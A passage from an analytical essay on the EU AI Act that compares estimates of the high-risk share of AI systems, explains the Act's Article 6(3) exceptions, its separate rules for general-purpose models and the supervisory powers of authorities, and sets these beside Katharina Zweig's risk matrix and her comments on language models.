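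One of the remaining cases was an advertising screen that categorises passers-by and changes its ads to suit them. The heading in Annex III mentioned biometric categorisation, but the text below it covered only identification. The team thought the November 2022 draft had made the screen high-risk. This is hard to follow, because by their own account that draft still covered only remote identification.

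The unsettled cases barely affect the overall result. The high-risk share would be 30 percent if none of them were high-risk and 33 percent if all but the six about interaction were.

The paper also contains Zweig's clearest dated comments on the scope of the categories, which she and her three co-authors made about the drafts. Besides noting the gap in Article 7, they doubted that everything outside the listed categories was low-risk, and gave weather forecasting and smart-home applications as examples. They welcomed the later addition of critical digital infrastructure to Annex III. There is no known comment by Zweig on the categories in the final text.

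The team concluded that the fear of overregulation "does not seem to be confirmed" for this database, and noted that most of the high-risk systems were medical ones that already faced strict rules. This is a reasonable reading, but a count can't show whether the rules are excessive or too weak. That depends on whether the 160 systems need them and whether the 315 can do without them. The team could also have assessed each system with Krafft and Zweig's matrix, but sorted them only by the Act's categories.

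### Other estimates of the high-risk share

In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, disputed the 10 percent figure used to estimate costs. He pointed out that the study behind the assessment had assumed that high-risk systems made up 10 percent of AI investment and had admitted that the true share was unknown. He added that the sectors involved made up as much as 35 percent of the European economy. That figure is an upper limit on where high-risk systems might turn up, and is little evidence of how many there are.

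In 2026, the appliedAI Institute for Europe published a much larger count, *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*. The institute collected 2,451 uses of AI from the websites and product materials of 628 German start-ups. A language model helped to classify the uses, and legal experts reviewed the results. The institute then gave each start-up the category of its riskiest use.

| Estimate | Unit | High-risk | Transparency duties only | Low-risk |
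|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2021 | AI applications | 5–15% | – | – |
| Hauer and colleagues, 2021 draft | 514 products and projects | 31.1% | 7.6% | 61.3% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe, final Act | 559 start-ups | 25.4% | 26.3% | 48.3% |

The Commission estimated a share of applications, but the appliedAI Institute for Europe uses a share of start-ups to conclude that the estimate does not hold for German AI start-ups. A start-up in this study has about four uses on average. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had just one high-risk use, those uses would make up only 6 percent of all 2,451. The true share could be much higher, but the figure for start-ups doesn't show that the Commission was wrong.

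The count by Hauer and colleagues is a better test in this respect because its unit is closer to an application. Its result is about twice the Commission's upper limit. But a database that attracts many medical research projects will contain many medical devices. The 2021 draft also defined AI more broadly, to include statistical methods in general, so a few entries might not count as AI today.

The growth in generative AI start-ups explains the rise in transparency duties. Hardly any existed when Hauer and colleagues received their data, and 59.5 percent of the 111 in the institute's sample had transparency duties without being high-risk.

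The two groups also draw nearly opposite lessons from similar numbers. Hauer and colleagues see a low-risk majority and little reason to worry about overregulation. The institute, whose study received funding from the Bavarian digital ministry to help companies comply, sees a heavy burden and recommends postponing the duties. The size of the burden depends largely on the cost per system, which neither study measured. The appliedAI Institute for Europe cites an estimate of €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one product at a company with 50 employees. It matters little to a start-up with one product whether 10 or 30 percent of other companies face the same expense.

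### What the final text clarified

Some of the disputed cases would be easier to classify under the 2024 text. The duty to disclose a chatbot now covers only systems that interact "directly" with people, and what counts as obvious depends on how a reasonably well-informed and observant person would see it. Annex III now lists biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected attributes. An advertising screen that guesses ethnicity would fall under it, but whether one that guesses only age and sex would do so depends on what "protected" means.

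The definition of a safety component hardly changed between the draft and the 2024 text. According to the preamble, safety components of critical infrastructure directly protect the system or people but are not needed for the system to work. This explanation would probably exclude software that forecasts grid losses so that the operator can buy power in advance, but it does not help with products such as the hearing aid. The appliedAI Institute for Europe had the same difficulty with a tool that predicts battery failures. It could not classify 69 of its 628 start-ups, because information was missing or because the category depended on where customers would use the product.

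The final text also introduced a new question. Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. This can apply if the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work a human has already finished
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a human properly reviews the case
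- performs a preparatory task for an assessment

The exceptions never apply to a system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate things such as their work performance, finances or behaviour. A program that converts CVs into a standard format may escape the high-risk rules, but one that ranks the applicants will not. Without the profiling rule, the last condition could have been a large loophole from Zweig's point of view, since her definition of an ADM system includes software that only prepares a decision. The rule fits her emphasis on software that evaluates people, though that is an inference from her earlier work.

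Neither count reflects these exceptions, so both may overstate the high-risk share. The effect on the German database is limited because the exceptions apply only to Annex III. Even if all 25 Annex III systems qualified for an exception, 26 percent of the sample would still be high-risk.

The larger problem is that the company makes this judgment about its own product. Gasiola and colleagues note that the Act lists the four conditions without general criteria for a "significant" risk, and that the Commission has never presented a method for calculating it. They warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose the method or adjust a system's measurable features to get a lower category. The matrix has a similar weakness near its class boundaries, but people outside the company would take part in the rating.

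*Self-Service or Not?* (2026) also describes applying the rules as "far from straightforward". Researchers built a web tool for the paper to guide practitioners through the classification. The Act had required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026. The Commission published a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) by the compliance company Secure Privacy. The guidelines will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can rule authoritatively on where the high-risk category begins.

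## General-purpose models and enforcement

A general-purpose AI model has no particular use when its maker releases it, so a scheme that rates uses cannot assign it a risk level. The same language model can draft a birthday card or rank job applicants. It can do the work of both the poet and the judge in Zweig's early talks, which she gave before such models were in everyday use.

Krafft and Zweig did not anticipate this either in their 2019 study. They treat the output of an ADM system as a single number, such as a risk value between 0 and 1 or one of the 39 no-claims classes in German car insurance. A birthday card is plainly not a decision about anyone. A written assessment of an applicant is harder to classify, because a recruiter can use it like a number even though it isn't one. If the recruiter asks the model for a ranking, the output fits the definition again.

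### The Act's second track

The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations. By February 2023, *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2023) had argued that the draft's risk-based approach was too limited because the makers of such systems do not build them for a specific context, and because a huge number of people can use them for almost anything.

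The final Act therefore has separate rules for models in addition to its risk levels for AI systems. Schoebel (2025), in *Der AI Act und die Wissenschaftsfreiheit*, presents the two together and divides the models into ordinary general-purpose models and those with systemic risk.

Providers must document their models, respect copyright, give companies that build on the models the information they need, and publish a summary of the training content. When these duties began in August 2025, Junge Welt's *Neue EU-Regeln für KI treten in Kraft* (2025) reported that developers would have to name the sources of their training data and disclose whether they had scraped websites. Providers of free, open-source models do not have to write the documentation or inform companies that build on the models, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

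The Act presumes such a risk when training a model takes more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that Kuqi and Mueller (2025) also discuss. 10,000 AI chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second would reach it in about 29 days. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The provider can argue that the model is harmless despite its size. If the Commission is not convinced, the provider has to test the model for dangerous behaviour (including by deliberately attacking it), reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

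Training computation measures what went into a model, which is at best a rough guide to the harm it can do. As training methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations. The Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate smaller models on other grounds, such as their abilities or reach. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there.

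Article 25 connects the two tracks. Annex III applies to the purpose that a provider intends, so a general chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone could rank applicants with it. An employer who uses it that way changes the intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties from December 2027. The chatbot's maker must then supply documentation and technical help, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, and a sentence in the terms of use may be enough to do that. In that case, the employer would have to give the authorities information about training data it has never seen.

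This is a good argument for regulating the model itself. Its maker is the only company that knows how it was trained, and can correct a flaw once for thousands of products. Rules for uses also miss harms that involve no listed use, such as a criminal getting a model to help with a cyberattack. At the Science Media Center's briefing *Endspurt beim AI Act* (January 2024), a panellist called the minimum safety rules for such models fairly proportionate. But model rules can't replace rules for uses, because a test of the model alone will not reveal that an employer has told it to prefer applicants without career breaks.

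### Zweig on language models

Zweig is not known to have commented on the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Her dated comments on language models mostly concern what people should use them for. According to its subtitle, her 2025 book explains what chatbots and AI agents are good for, where they make mistakes and where readers need to be careful.

According to TUM Campus Heilbronn's *Humans Still Call the Shots*, Zweig said in a public talk in Heilbronn in November 2025 that people should never use AI to make decisions, predict risks or grade school essays. She also said they should use only AI systems whose quality they can verify. Both are recommendations to users rather than proposals for a law.

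Taken literally, the first is much stricter than the matrix. Krafft and Zweig would allow software that selects job applicants or predicts a borrower's reliability, as long as inspectors can check it. The talk was mainly about language models, so Zweig may not have meant to rule out every credit score.

Zweig is more specific about when to use AI in a chapter she wrote for *KI im Betrieb*, a 2025 handbook on AI at work. The handbook's co-editor Ernesto Klengel, a labour lawyer, summarised the chapter in August 2025 on the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung podcast *Wie KI die Arbeitswelt verändert*. According to Klengel, Zweig accepts AI for factual questions whose answers someone can check, such as what the courts have ruled on a legal point. She advises against it in unique situations, such as a company's response to the Covid pandemic, and for value judgments, where experts may disagree and have to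 give reasons.

Klengel concludes that employers should not use AI to make staffing decisions, or perhaps even to prepare them. Zweig takes a similar view of hiring. In Saatkorn's undated podcast episode *How Dangerous Is AI in Recruiting*, she describes hiring decisions as value judgments, which machines handle especially badly.

This adds a test that the matrix lacks, namely whether anyone can tell that a decision was wrong. A biopsy can confirm or refute a finding of breast cancer, but nothing that happens later can show whether the second-best applicant should have got the job. An employer could meet every documentation duty in the Act and still have no way to tell whether a hiring decision was wrong.

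Her claims about what the technology can do need more caution, because they date quickly. In Heilbronn she said that a language model asked to grade an essay produces text that only looks like an evaluation, because it was trained to measure features such as word choice and sentence length. That explanation fits older essay-scoring programs better than language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text. She also reported an experiment with one essay, in which none of the AI's suggestions for improvement suited the text. The result is a useful warning about the models of the time, but it can't establish a permanent limit.

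Her other example was a complaints chatbot that asked her for an American phone number. When she explained that European numbers are different, it told her to enter the last ten digits. The company had not planned for European customers. A better model might not have helped if the form behind the chatbot accepted only ten digits.

According to Klengel's summary from August 2025, Zweig thought that AI systems were far from setting their own tasks or finding their own data sources, and that current methods would not get them there. The claim about data sources was already doubtful, because AI agents could by then search the web and choose sources for themselves, although a person still set the task. In Heilbronn she expected machines to take over 80 percent of the routine work that fills 20 percent of people's time, which would be 16 percent of all working time. On the Saatkorn podcast she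 predicted that the hype about language models would collapse and feared that this would damage more valuable kinds of AI. The English show notes describe her as convinced of the collapse, while the German ones say only that the hype might not last.

Her argument about responsibility depends much less on the state of the technology. "That's technology, there's no entity behind it," she said in Heilbronn, and she wants a person to answer for each decision. A rejected applicant could not hold even a more accurate model to account.

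### One model in several classes

The matrix can be applied to a general-purpose model by rating each use separately, as with YouTube's autoplay for adults and for toddlers. The classes for hiring and election ads below come from Krafft and Zweig's work. The other two classes, and the application to language models, are inferences.

| Use of the same language model | Class in the matrix | Category under the AI Act |
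|---|---|---|
| Drafting a birthday card | 0 | Minimal risk |
| Answering customers' complaints | 0 or 1, higher if customers cannot reach a human | Transparency duties |
| Ranking job applicants | 2 | High-risk |
| Deciding which voters see which election ads | 3 | High-risk |

Operators would have trouble meeting the duties of the higher risk classes with a language model. In class 2, the operator has to state which characteristics the system uses. A conventional scoring program may have a list of 20 variables, but a language model processes the whole CV, and its output may depend on a hobby or a turn of phrase. Class 3 excluded neural networks in 2019, so a language model could not be used to choose the audience for election ads. The Act would allow both uses if the provider met the high-risk requirements.

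Another question is whether the training data suit the purpose. In slides for a talk to German district administrators, the Algorithm Accountability Lab (2019) argued that society must decide whether data are a suitable basis for answering a social question. Even truthful data show only part of reality and need interpretation. A works council can at least ask an employer why it chose the records of its past employees to train a hiring program, whereas nobody chose a general-purpose model's training data with that employer's vacancies in mind.

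The matrix also gives a reason to assess the model itself. If most employers' screening tools ran on the same model, an applicant it misjudged could apply elsewhere and be misjudged in the same way. Dependence would rise, as it would if all insurers bought their driver score from one company. No single employer would notice this, and rating each tool separately would not reveal it. The Act's criterion of 10,000 business users is closer to this concern than its computing threshold.

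### What inspectors need

The European Commission gave the opacity of many algorithms as one reason for the Act, saying in its questions and answers on the law that opacity can hamper the enforcement of existing rules on safety and fundamental rights. Krafft and Zweig had started from the same problem, so the duties they propose begin in class 1 with disclosure and an interface for black-box audits.

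Inspectors need an interface because discrimination is often detectable only across many applications. Suppose a screening tool recommends 30 percent of equally qualified men and 25 percent of women. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap at the usual level of statistical significance, inspectors need about 1,250 test applications from each group. They could hardly post 2,500 invented applications to one employer, but they could submit them through an interface in an afternoon. The result would establish the gap but not its cause, so the higher classes add access to the data.

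A quality figure can mislead someone who doesn't know how people use the system. Krafft and Zweig describe software from the Canadian company Winterlight Labs that looked for signs of Alzheimer's disease in people's speech. Its developers had trained it on native English speakers with a particular dialect, and it learned to associate short pauses with the illness. It did well on the original data but later wrongly flagged people who paused because they were less familiar with English or with the dialect. The original accuracy figure was correct only for people like those in the training data.

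The ExamAI project of the German Informatics Society (Gesellschaft für Informatik) likewise found it unclear how anyone could verify requirements for AI systems in practice. Its audit framework starts with the situation in which people use a system, then covers the software's life cycle, the ADM system, the structure of decisions around it and finally the individual decisions.

Zweig's lab had experienced the limits of outside testing in its 2017 study of Google. The lab found without the company's help that the volunteers' result lists were very similar. This ruled out strong personalisation for these searches and users, regardless of what Google's software was doing internally.

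If the lists had been very different, the lab could not have reliably determined from outside whether Google was responding to a user's location, language or past searches, or testing two versions of its software. The study also depended on volunteers who installed the plug-in, and they may not resemble the average voter. It covered only searches for politicians and parties, so the finding does not extend to other topics, such as medical advice. The finding also could not guarantee similar results at the next election, which is a good argument for the continuous checks Zweig wanted.

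Outsiders can question a public chatbot even more easily than they could test Google. But an employer's hiring tool adds its own instructions and data to the underlying model, and only the employer can give outsiders access to that combination.

### Who checks under the Act

For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the first check itself. It compares its quality management and technical documentation with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in the EU database. The provider must keep the documents for ten years in case an authority asks for them.

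That authority is the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether AI systems on the market obey the Act. For high-risk systems, it can demand the documentation and full access to the training and test data. It can also obtain the source code if it needs it and other checks have not been enough. If a provider has wrongly declared an Annex III system not to be high-risk, the authority can make the provider comply, and can fine it if it did so to evade the rules.

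The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| What Krafft and Zweig want inspectors to have | High-risk systems under the Act | General-purpose models under the Act |
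|---|---|---|
| Interface for black-box audits | No permanent interface; the authority can test a system it investigates | No permanent interface; the Commission can demand one for an evaluation |
| Quality measure and results | Accuracy stated in the instructions for the deployer | Test results in documentation for the AI Office |
| Place in the decision process | Public bodies, lenders and some insurers must describe it | Unknown when the model is released |
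| Training data (class 3) | Full access for the authority on request | Public summary; more for the AI Office on request |

The Act lets authorities see more of a high-risk hiring tool than inspectors could in class 2, but only if they decide to look. A permanent interface would make routine testing easy, and inspectors would not have to wait for a complaint. The Act also gives outside researchers no right to test AI systems. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers apply for internal data from very large platforms and search engines, which could help them repeat the Google study but not study hiring software.

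The gap in the third row affects employment, the use Zweig has discussed most. Before public bodies and lenders deploy a high-risk system, they must complete an assessment describing how they will use it, whom it will affect and who will oversee it. Private employers generally do not have to do this, though they must inform their staff about the system.

A hiring tool built on another company's model also falls under two supervisors. The national authority examines the tool, and the Commission examines the model. If the authority cannot get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. If one company makes both the model and the tool, the AI Office can supervise the tool as well.

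Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for member states to name their authorities. Kempe-Müller and Wybitul (2025), in *Ein bedeutender Schritt in der KI-Regulierung*, warned companies that even minor breaches could bring sanctions from that date, but Germany had not yet decided who would impose them. The governing coalition had collapsed at the end of 2024, as Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* explains, and a draft law followed only in September 2025. It made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecommunications and energy networks, the central authority. The Bundestag scheduled its final vote for 11 June 2026, according to *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), and Germany now has its implementing law.

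The Act limits how far a country can centralise enforcement. Authorities that already inspect products such as medical devices normally check the AI in them too, and financial regulators normally supervise the high-risk systems of banks. For police, migration and court systems, the Act requires the supervisor to be a data protection authority or a body with similar independence. This division could bring in people who know how each sector uses its software, which Krafft and Zweig considered essential, but it also spreads scarce technical expertise over several offices.

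Zweig is not known to have taken a public position on self-assessment by providers, the Commission's powers or the German law. Her 2019 work suggests that she would welcome the authorities' access to data but regret the absence of a permanent interface, though this is an inference.

In companies, works councils can fill part of the gap. Klengel points out that they can negotiate rules for a particular use without waiting for the courts to interpret the Act, and Zweig had called in July 2019 for them to be involved. Although rejected applicants have no seat on the works council, it can find out whether recruiters read the applications a system ranks low or stop at the top ten, which no test of the software would reveal.
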